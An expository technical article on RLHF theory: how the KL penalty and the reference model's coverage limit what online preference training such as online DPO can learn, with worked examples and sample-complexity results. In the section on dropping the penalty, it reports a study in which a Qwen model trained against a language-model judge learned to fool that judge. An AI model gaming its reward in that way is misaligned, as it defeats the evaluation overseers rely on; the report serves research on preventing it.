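# How the reference model's coverage limits online RLHF

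## Preference training, the reference model and what coverage means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about its responses, rather than on text for it to imitate. It comes late in the making of a model. Developers first pretrain the model to predict large amounts of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and only after that start collecting preferences: a person, or another model standing in for one, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better. The model that enters this last stage is the reference model, or reference policy, π_ref. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for any rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. For a language model the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response.)

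Training starts by sampling from the reference model, and a penalty then discourages the trained model from drifting away from it. If the reference model would give a good response only once in a million tries, training will rarely sample that response, and adopting it would incur a large penalty. Coverage is the general term for how much probability the reference model gives to the responses that training ought to end up with. Researchers disagree about how much poor coverage limits training, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as a limit.

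### One round of online RLHF

In offline preference training, developers collect all the comparisons before training starts. In online RLHF, the model keeps producing new responses during training and a judge keeps comparing them. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a sequence of rounds. In each round, the current model receives a prompt x and generates two responses, y₁ and y₂, by ordinary sampling, though some versions draw y₂ from the reference model instead. The judge picks one, the labeled pair joins the dataset, and an update on the enlarged dataset produces the model for the next round.

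Statisticians call this a contextual dueling bandit. In a standard contextual bandit, a learner sees a context, chooses one action, or "arm", and receives a numerical payoff. In the dueling version, as *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) defines it, the learner chooses two arms and finds out only which one won. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) applies this definition to language models, treating prompts as contexts and responses as arms. The definition fits well enough, but language models have far more arms than the older applications did. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so no learner can try them all.

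Judges are noisy, and the usual way to describe the noise is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of y₁ beating y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal reward are equally likely to win. A response whose reward is higher by 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 percent of the time. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities of a judge's choices. The model also rules out circular preferences, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *When Greedy Sampling Explores*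 (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) therefore also consider a more general model with no hidden reward, but Bradley–Terry remains the more common assumption.

### The penalized objective

Reward alone makes a poor target. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a safety reward: the surest way to maximize it is to avoid answering anything. When the reward is itself an estimate, learned from earlier comparisons, there is the further trouble that it is accurate only for responses like those in the comparisons. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

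J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the responses that the model π gives. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the trained model's probability of giving a response divided by the reference model's. A density ratio of 50 means that the trained model gives the response fifty times as often as the reference model did. The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small β lets it move further away. Because the average runs over the trained model's own responses (hence "reverse" KL), giving up an old response adds fairly little to the divergence, while taking up one that the reference model hardly ever gives adds much more. If the trained model gives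 any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model, the divergence is infinite.

The papers define η differently. Wang et al. and Wu et al. write η for 1/β, so a larger η means a weaker penalty, while Xiong et al. write η for β itself.

A small example illustrates the two terms. Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 0.217, so e^(1/β) is about 100. The best response, C, is also the rarest.

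| Response | Reward | Probability under π_ref | Probability under the optimal policy π* | Density ratio, π*/π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.321 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.321 | 3.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | 0.357 | 35.7 |

The reference model's average reward is 0.055, and it has no penalty. A model that always answered C would have a reward of 1, but its density ratio on C would be 100. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the penalty would be 0.217 times 4.6, or 1. Its score would be zero, lower than the reference model's 0.055. The optimal model multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Its average reward is 0.52 and its penalty is 0.29, for a score of about 0.22, and it answers C only a little more than a third of the time.

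### Online DPO

The standard algorithm in this setting is online DPO. Earlier RLHF systems fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) observed that for the optimal policy, β times the log density ratio equals the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so the language model can serve as its own reward model. DPO therefore fits the comparisons directly. For a pair with winner y₊ and loser y₋, it minimizes −log σ(β log[π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)]). Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, by more when the model currently ranks the two the wrong way round. DPO began as an offline method. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same loss online by repeatedly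 sampling two responses from the current model, having a second language model pick one, and updating on the result. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because nothing steers the sampling toward responses that would be informative to judge. In the example above, 81 percent of the first pairs would be A against A, and only 2 percent would include C.

Online training clearly helps in practice. Guo and colleagues found that human raters on a summarization task preferred online DPO 64 percent of the time and offline DPO 8 percent of the time, with the rest ties. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions. The untrained model scored 27 percent, offline DPO 53 and online DPO 83. GRPO,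 a popular reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against the average of a group drawn for the same prompt, reached 75. These gains are not evidence about coverage, because fresh samples keep the comparisons relevant to the model as it changes, and would do so even if every improved response had been common under the reference model.

### Measuring coverage

The coverage coefficient C(π*) is the largest density ratio between the optimal penalized policy and the reference model, over all prompts and responses. In the example it is 35.7. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) informally describes it as the number of responses one must draw from the reference model before getting a high reward. This is roughly right, but the expected number of draws to get C is 100. The coefficient is lower because the optimal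 policy gives C only 36 percent of the time. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage by the expected number of draws, averaged over prompts, which is 100 in the example.

The wait for C does not depend on β, but C(π*) does: it approaches 100 as β shrinks and 1 as β grows. A coefficient close to 1 can therefore mean either that the reference model already answers well or that the penalty is so heavy that the optimal policy hardly differs from the reference model.

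Concentrability, C_conc(Π), takes the same maximum over every policy in a class Π, usually all the models that training could produce, not just the optimal one. If Π contains every way of dividing probability among the three responses, the extreme case is the policy that always answers C, and C_conc(Π) is 100. If the rewards of A and C are swapped, the optimal policy answers A 99 percent of the time and C(π*) drops to 1.1. Concentrability stays at 100 because the class still contains the policy that always answers C, even though that policy is now useless. Requiring low concentrability is therefore much more demanding than requiring low C(π*), and it is rarely realistic for language models because they have so many possible responses. Xie and colleagues avoid this requirement by using a third quantity, coverability, which replaces the reference model with the best distribution anyone could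 have chosen. Confusingly, they write coverability as C_cov(Π), while Foster and colleagues write C_cov(π*) for the coverage coefficient.

Nobody can compute a maximum over 10^470 responses, so experiments rely on repeated sampling. Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the one that scores best. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If C is the only correct answer in the example, pass@1 rises from 1 percent under the reference model to 36 percent under the optimal policy, but the reference model's pass@64 is 47 percent. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove that a form of coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. For reinforcement learning, they write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

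### Four senses in which coverage could be a limit

A claim that training cannot get beyond the reference model may concern the objective, feedback, computation or the observed behavior of trained models. Disputes in this literature often come from confusing these four kinds of claim.

The objective limits the policy even when the learner has perfect information. Wu and colleagues show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, no policy that is optimal under the penalty can give a response more than e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference model. In the example, C stays at 36 percent no matter how many comparisons anyone collects, and only a smaller β or a different reference model would change that.

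Feedback concerns how many judgments the learner needs to get close to that optimum. Xie and colleagues constructed a problem with two possible responses, the better one rare under the reference model, in which online DPO can remain far from the optimum for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 comparisons. The failure comes from how online DPO samples responses, since a learner that deliberately showed the judge the rare response would need very few comparisons.

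A judge can evaluate a rare answer only after the learner produces it, though, and every draw from a model takes computation whether or not anyone judges the result. Foster and colleagues therefore count draws separately from judgments. They prove, for a simple family of models, that an algorithm that needs few judgments must still make a number of draws that grows with C(π*), up to a ceiling exponential in 1/β. Updating the model also takes computation. Huang and colleagues studied REINFORCE, the basic method of raising the probability of sampled responses in proportion to their reward. They built a case in which the reference model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE can need exponentially many steps because early training lowers that response's probability.

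Experimenters measure observed behavior by comparing a model before and after training, usually by pass@k, but gains in pass@k need careful interpretation. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports that on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, training with a reward that carried no information about the environment raised pass@64 from 56 to 87 percent. That gain did not come from feedback about which actions work. Before training, 63 percent of the model's actions failed, so some of the improvement may just reflect better-formed commands.

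Two apparent contradictions show how easily the senses of coverage are confused. Xie and colleagues prove that deliberate exploration can succeed whether or not the reference model has good coverage, while Foster and colleagues prove that coverage is necessary. Both are right, because the first result counts judgments and the second counts draws. Wu and colleagues prove that plain sampling without any exploration bonus is efficient, which seems to clash with the 134,000 comparisons. Their bound on the total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but it also contains the factor e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10^43 at β = 0.01.

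## Why the optimum under a KL penalty stays close to the reference model

Even a learner that knew the reward of every response and had unlimited computation would end training at the policy that maximizes J_β. All sides of the dispute accept the same formula for this policy. The formula shows how much the KL penalty alone limits the model, apart from any shortage of feedback or samples.

### Deriving the optimal policy

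For a prompt x, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

This is the Gibbs policy. To see that no other policy scores higher, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Put that in place of the reward in J_β, and the reference probabilities cancel. For any policy π,

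J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum and its score is β log Z. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity, and *EXACT* (2026) derives the same policy through a longer argument using Lagrange multipliers. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, Z is 2.8 and β log Z is 0.22, which matches the score given there.

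*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) in the role of the evidence. The comparison is clearest for two responses y and y′, where Z drops out:

π*(y|x)/π*(y′|x) = [π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] · exp((r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/β).

The optimal odds depend only on the reference model's odds and the difference in reward.

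### The bound on density ratios

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor exp(r/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β). Z is the average of that factor over the reference model's responses, so it lies in the same range. The density ratio π*/π_ref is the factor divided by Z, so it lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). This is Lemma 1 of Wu and colleagues. Because of the lower bound, the optimum never reduces a response's probability to zero. At β = 0.1, even the worst response keeps at least about 1/22,000 of its reference probability.

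If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does the optimal policy, because it multiplies the reference probability by a finite factor. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same condition from the KL penalty, which would be infinite if the policy gave such a response positive probability. Exact zeros are unusual in language models because the final layer gives every token some positive probability, so in practice the concern is responses with tiny probabilities.

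The bound also holds without a hidden reward. Under general preferences, theorists define the optimum as the equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which each maximizes its chance of producing the winning response minus the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues hold the opponent fixed at its equilibrium policy. This leaves the ordinary penalized problem, with the chance of beating the opponent's response as the reward, so the equilibrium is again a Gibbs policy. Its formula depends on the equilibrium policy itself, but the same bounds follow because the chance of winning also lies between 0 and 1.

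The two models do put β on different scales. A response that beats every other response every time still ties with itself, and its chance of winning against the equilibrium policy is exactly 0.5 higher than any other response's. Its odds therefore rise by a factor of e^(1/(2β)), or 148 at β = 0.1. Under Bradley–Terry, a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins only 73 percent of the time, yet at the same β its odds rise by a factor of 22,000.

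### A one-in-a-million behavior

Suppose a good behavior has reward 1 and reference probability p = 10⁻⁶, and everything else has reward 0. Then the normalizing constant is Z = 1 − p + p·e^(1/β), and the optimal policy produces the good behavior with probability p·e^(1/β)/Z.

| β | e^(1/β) | Behavior's probability under π* | Density ratio | Score of π* | Score of always giving the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
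| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% | 148 | 0.00003 | −1.76 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 21,600 | 0.002 | −0.38 |
| 0.0724 | 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 99.8% | 998,000 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the behavior's probability from about 2% to about 99.8%. The change is abrupt because a reward of 1 adds 1/β to the log-odds, which start at −13.8. That adds 10 at β = 0.1 and 20 at β = 0.05.

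At β = 0.1, the untrained reference model is within about 0.002 of the best possible score, although it misses nearly all the reward. A guarantee that training gets within 0.01 of the best score therefore doesn't ensure that the policy learns the behavior. At β = 0.05, missing the behavior lowers the score by 0.31, so the policy would have to learn it to meet the same guarantee. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identity above to multi-step problems, where any policy's score still falls short of the optimum by β times its divergence from the optimal policy.

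### When a behavior is worth adopting

The last column of the table comes from comparing the gain in reward with the KL penalty. If the model always gives the behavior, and keeps the reference model's proportions among responses that show it, every density ratio is 1/p and the penalty is β·log(1/p). The gain in reward is almost exactly 1. Always giving the behavior therefore beats leaving the reference model unchanged only if β·log(1/p) is less than 1, which means p must be greater than e^(−1/β). That threshold is about one in 22,000 at β = 0.1 and one in 485 million at β = 0.05.

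The optimal policy's probability of a behavior falls gradually as the behavior becomes rarer under the reference model. A behavior ten times rarer than the threshold gets about 9 percent of the optimal policy's probability, and one a hundred times rarer gets about 1 percent. Much below that, even a fully informed learner would almost never produce the behavior.

A gain of 1 is generous because it assumes the alternatives earn no reward. If the behavior improves on the alternatives by Δ, the threshold becomes e^(−Δ/β). Suppose the reference model also gives some ordinary correct answer 10 percent of the time. If the rare behavior earns the same reward, it remains 100,000 times less likely than the ordinary answer at every β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this case because equal rewards are common when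 a program only marks answers right or wrong. It proposes adding enough reward to the rare correct answer to offset its low reference probability, which in this example takes a bonus of β·log(100,000), or 0.58 at β = 0.05. If the rare behavior instead earned 0.1 more than the ordinary answer, its odds against that answer would rise by a factor of only 7.4 at the same β.

### Does the bound guarantee coverage?

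The reference model always covers the optimum, because C(π*) can never exceed e^(1/β), and the guarantees for greedy sampling depend on this bound. They are useful only if the bound is small enough. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, which might be tolerable when a computer judges the responses but far too large when people do. At β = 0.05 it is 4.9 × 10⁸, and at β = 0.001 it is about 10^434, which on a log scale is not far short of the 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

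The true ratio also cannot exceed 1/p, because no probability can exceed one. In the one-in-a-million example, the ratio is always within a factor of two of the smaller of e^(1/β) and 1/p. The bound is small when the penalty is heavy enough that the optimum mostly ignores the rare behavior. Once the penalty is light enough for the optimum to produce the behavior often, the ratio is close to 1/p, so coverage gets worse the rarer the behavior is. The reference model always covers the optimum, but that guarantee is of little use for teaching the model something it almost never does.

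### Reverse and forward KL

This argument depends on the direction of the divergence. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the usual summary that forward KL encourages a model to cover everything in the target distribution, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on one part. A forward KL penalty therefore discourages the model from dropping old responses but does almost nothing to stop it from adopting a new one.

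The optimum changes accordingly. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, derive it as

π(y|x) = β·π_ref(y|x)/(λ − r(x, y)),

where λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, λ is barely above 1, so everything with reward 0 keeps about β of the probability and the good behavior gets the rest. That is 90 percent at β = 0.1, against 2.2 percent under reverse KL. For any β below 1, the share stays near 1 − β however small p becomes, so there is no adoption threshold like the one above and no bound on the density ratio that depends on β alone. Even a response with reference probability zero leaves the forward divergence finite. Zhao and colleagues point out that a learner with only the reference model's data may then be unable to identify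 the optimum, since the data contain nothing about such responses.

Forward KL doesn't reliably preserve variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the probability left outside the best strategy is at most β(1 − p)/Δ, where p is now that strategy's reference probability and Δ its lead over the next best. When β is small, nearly all the probability therefore goes to one strategy. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that weak penalties in either direction tend to concentrate the optimum on a single high-reward region. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL on mathematical reasoning with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept the outputs too random.

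Code written to penalize reverse KL can end up following the gradient of forward KL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, estimates the penalty on a sampled response as π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1. Averaged over the current model's responses, this equals the reverse KL. But if the code differentiates the estimate sample by sample and ignores how changing π changes which responses are sampled, the average gradient is that of forward KL. Zhao and colleagues note that several published methods effectively use forward KL because of how they are implemented. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the estimator by weighting each sample by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when drawn. For runs that used the uncorrected estimator, the Gibbs bound may describe the stated objective better than the one the optimizer followed.

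### Penalties used in practice

Published values of β are small for tasks where a program can verify the answers. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value, DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, and NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used 0.0001. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which covers a medical model, omitted the penalty from its main runs. The adoption threshold for a gain of 1 is about 10⁻¹¹ at β = 0.04 and about 10⁻⁴³⁴ at β = 0.001. In theory, then, the penalty in these runs rules out almost nothing that would turn failure into success.

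Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so these numbers depend on the scale of the reward. The same β is ten times weaker with a reward model whose scores range from −5 to 5 than with a reward between 0 and 1. GRPO, which DeepSeek-R1 used, also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong responses becomes about 4, and if half are correct it becomes 2. A nominal β of 0.001 then acts more like 0.00025 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, and this effective value changes as the model improves.

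A small penalty can still slow training. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that raising β to 0.04 in GRPO delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than its own method, and attributed the lower accuracy to the pull toward the base model. The optimum at 0.04 still permits large departures from the base model, so it doesn't obviously explain this result alone. More likely, the penalty holds back each update during training. By contrast, in a HuatuoGPT-3 pilot with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, the model still learned knowledge supplied by a teacher model. Removing either of the method's two devices for learning from low-probability tokens made training fail within 100 steps.

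### Dropping the penalty

With right-or-wrong rewards, as β shrinks toward zero, the Gibbs policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, in their original proportions. At β = 0, the objective no longer depends on the reference model, so every policy that is always correct scores the same, including one that repeats a single answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse can begin before β reaches zero. If the network cannot represent the limiting distribution exactly, a small β favors any policy that is correct slightly more often, however far it is from the reference model.

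Whether dropping the KL penalty helps depends heavily on the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When a rule checked the answers, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 52 percent without the penalty and 44 percent with it, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 73 percent without it and 72 percent with it. When a language model judged the answers, the larger model scored 55.5 percent with the penalty but 1.9 percent without it, far below its starting point of 37.5 percent, because it had learned to fool the judge. These results are consistent with the practice the paper describes, in which the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards and the Kimi team kept it for stability.

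Removing the KL penalty can destabilize training even when answers can be checked. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a Gemma model to write database queries without the penalty (β = 0), and its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. Accuracy then stopped improving, and a small penalty early in training prevented this. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that removing the penalty in a trillion-parameter model led to a collapse in entropy and eventually in reward. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a small Qwen model trained without the penalty got better at chat but much worse at mathematics. These runs show that the penalty has uses besides keeping rewards accurate, but none shows a model reaching behaviors that a penalty had made unreachable.

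### Resetting the reference model

Some developers keep the KL penalty but replace the reference model during training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* made the same replacement when validation scores fell or stopped improving, arguing that a fixed reference model penalizes useful changes and that its penalty can come to dominate training.

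If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so m stages produce the same policy as a single stage with a penalty of β/m toward the original model. The one-in-a-million behavior would go from 2.2 percent after one stage at β = 0.1 to 99.8 percent after two. A response with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero after any number of resets.

Real training runs need not reach those optima, and the training procedure affects where they end up. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with fixed penalties on summarizing Reddit posts, using a separate reward model as the final judge. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62 to 78 percent, and no fixed β matched them. For the largest Qwen model tested, the win rate was 82.5 percent without resets and 82.0 percent with them. They attribute the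 gains to long training between resets, which they say settles the model in regions where the learned reward is more accurate. A formula for the optimum under a known reward cannot account for this effect.

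## The view that learning can only reward what the model already samples

The Gibbs formula describes where a learner would end up if it already knew every reward. The case for coverage as a hard limit starts from the fact that a real learner has to infer rewards from judgments, and a judge can only judge responses that a model has produced. A response with probability p takes 1/p draws on average to appear once. With two draws per round, a one-in-a-million response takes about half a million rounds, and has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in that time.

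Until the model samples a good response, training has no signal that favors it. If responses share no parameters, a DPO update on one pair directly adjusts only those two responses and leaves the unsampled ones in the same proportions to one another. Pushing down a bad response frees some probability, but a rare good response receives only a share proportional to its own small probability. GRPO has the same problem with right-or-wrong rewards, because when every answer in a group is wrong, each one scores the group average and the reward produces no update. Even when a good response is first sampled, one judgment is weak evidence of its quality because the judge is noisy.

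### A two-response problem that defeats online DPO

Xie and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem, using the two-response problem mentioned earlier. For its single prompt, response a has reward 1 and response b has reward ½. The reference model samples a with probability ε = e^(−1/(8β)) and b otherwise. The learner only has to choose between two policies, the reference model and the optimal policy π*, so the difficulty doesn't come from searching a large class. For any β below about 0.087, with constant probability (roughly 37 percent, from the proof), every policy online DPO produces during the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds scores at least 1/8 below the optimum.

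| β | Probability of a under π_ref | Shortfall of the reference model | Rounds covered by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 0.334 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 0.374 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 0.375 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 0.375 | 36 billion |

The KL penalty does not cause the learner's failure here. A gain of ½ is enough to justify adopting a response whenever its reference probability exceeds e^(−1/(2β)), and the reference probability of *a* is far above that threshold. The probability of *a* under π* exceeds 99.9 percent in every row of the table.

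Online DPO starts at the reference model, so both draws in the first round are b with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε. When both are b, the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, and the loss is log 2 for every policy. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish π* from the reference model. The proof breaks the tie in favor of the reference model, so the next round starts from the same place. The chance that this happens in all T rounds is at least (1 − 2ε)^T, which is about 1/e when T = 1/(2ε), the theorem's ½·e^(1/(8β)).

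A learner that broke ties the other way would pick π* immediately, but only by guessing. A network trained by gradient descent wouldn't make that guess, because the gradient of the loss on two identical responses is zero and the network stays where it started. Even when a is compared with b, b has a 38 percent chance of winning. If it does, the reference model fits the data better than π* does, and the learner has to keep waiting.

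Sampling from the current model doesn't help, because the current model is still the reference model and fresh samples come from the same distribution as the old ones. The same argument applies to offline DPO and to versions that collect large batches between updates. Xie and colleagues present this failure as different from the lack of fresh samples, which researchers had often blamed for offline DPO's weakness. They also note that drawing both responses from the current model can stop a learner from exploring even when the reference model has good coverage, which is a reason to draw the second response from the reference model.

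The bound grows exponentially in 1/β because the construction makes response a rarer as β shrinks. It can do this because rarer responses are still worth adopting under a lighter penalty. For a response of fixed probability p, the wait is about 1/(2p) rounds at any β. The 1/8 in the exponent isn't special. If response a had probability e^(−0.4/β) under the reference model, the model's shortfall would be only about 0.1, but at β = 0.02 the wait would be about 240 million rounds.

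The theorem doesn't predict how long a training run at a given β will take. At β = 0.04, a common value for tasks with checkable answers, it covers 11 rounds. At β = 0.001 it covers about 10^54 rounds, but only because the good response then has a probability of about 10^−54, which nobody would expect ordinary sampling to find. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their experiments, which is outside the theorem's range. The 1/p wait does apply to real models, and its length depends on how rare the useful responses are.

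### How much coverage is enough?

A bad case shows that poor coverage can hurt, but not how much coverage a learner needs. Most of the positive results concern learners that get their judgments from a fixed dataset, usually sampled from the reference model. These results differ in which policies the reference model has to cover.

The most demanding condition is low concentrability, where the reference model covers every policy in the class. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that this condition is sufficient for offline DPO and, in the worst case, necessary. In their counterexample, the reference model gives positive probability to responses y₁ and y₂ and none to y₃. If DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low on both y₁ and y₂, and β = 0.1, each gets about 90.5 percent of its optimal probability. The remaining 9.5 percent goes to y₃, which makes the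 KL penalty infinite, so the policy scores minus infinity even though it fits the data almost perfectly.

That infinity arises only because the reference model gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero. If the probability were one in a billion, the same mistake would add a penalty of about 0.17. This is still a substantial loss for a reward error of 0.01, and a bad y₃ would also lower the average reward. Language models rarely give exact zeros, so the positive half of the result matters more in practice. It bounds DPO's shortfall by a constant times C_conc(Π)·√error, where the error is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses. If concentrability is ten times larger, the error must be a hundred times smaller to give the same guarantee.

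Song and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough for the older RLHF recipe with a separate reward model. They call this recipe online because the policy keeps producing new responses during training. However, the reward model scores those responses without a judge seeing them, so the feedback is offline by the definition used here. The new samples let the learner measure and control the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, including on responses missing from the dataset. If the learned rewards stay between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's divergence is at most 2R′/β. The reference model then only needs to cover policies within that bound.

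The ball can be very large. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, its radius is 20, large enough to include a policy that always gives a response to which the reference model assigns probability e^(−20), or about two in a billion. In the three-response example from the start, the radius is 9.2 and the policy that always answers C is 4.6 away. Covering the ball is then exactly as hard as covering every policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient, though always finite for a finite radius, can be exponentially large.

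To limit divergence from the reference model, HyPO adds to offline DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled samples. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model summarized Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2 to 46.4 percent. This improvement is what one would expect if offline DPO shifts probability onto responses its data doesn't cover. But the experiments didn't vary the reference model's coverage, so they don't test the coverage conditions.

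### Covering only the optimal policy

The weakest of these conditions is single-policy concentrability, which requires only that C(π*) be small. Methods that rely on it usually use pessimism, which means subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimated reward so that a response rare in the data can't look good by luck. Without pessimism, one overestimated reward on a rare response can pull the whole policy toward it. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for ordinary RLHF, because a KL penalty still permits very large density ratios and so is a poor substitute for pessimism.

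Xiong and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for rewards that are linear in a set of features. Their pessimistic offline learner needs data that are informative about the responses of the policy it hopes to match, not about every policy. They also analyzed an online learner that draws one response from its best policy so far and the other from the reference model. This learner explores passively, and its guarantee assumes an existing dataset that covers π* relative to the reference model and is about as large as the data still to come. They consider this realistic for language models, citing Llama 2, which had 1.5 million comparisons from open datasets and 1.4 million new ones. (A second version explores deliberately and drops the assumption.)

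Coverage in these results depends on features rather than density ratios. The comparisons must vary in the direction that separates the optimal policy's average response from the reference model's. A response can therefore be well covered without ever being sampled, if its features are combinations of those in the data. This standard is much easier to meet than one based on density ratios, but it assumes that the features determine the reward.

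### Necessary and sufficient

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, showed that single-policy concentrability is close to the exact requirement under reverse KL. A pessimistic learner can reach a given shortfall with a number of samples proportional to a single-policy coverage measure, and in the worst case every offline learner needs a number of samples that scales with at least C(π*). The two bounds don't quite match, because the upper bound measures coverage through features and the lower bound through density ratios. The main results are for noisy numerical rewards, and the paper extends them to pairwise comparisons.

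Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, closed the gap for problems with S prompts and A separate responses to each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the best possible worst-case shortfall after n samples is

- S·A·C(π*)/(βn) when n is larger than about S·A·C(π*)/β²;
- √(S·A·C(π*)/n) when n is smaller than that.

In both cases, doubling C(π*) doubles the number of samples needed. Halving the shortfall takes twice as much data in the first case and four times as much in the second. With fewer than about S·A·C(π*) samples, no algorithm can guarantee much.

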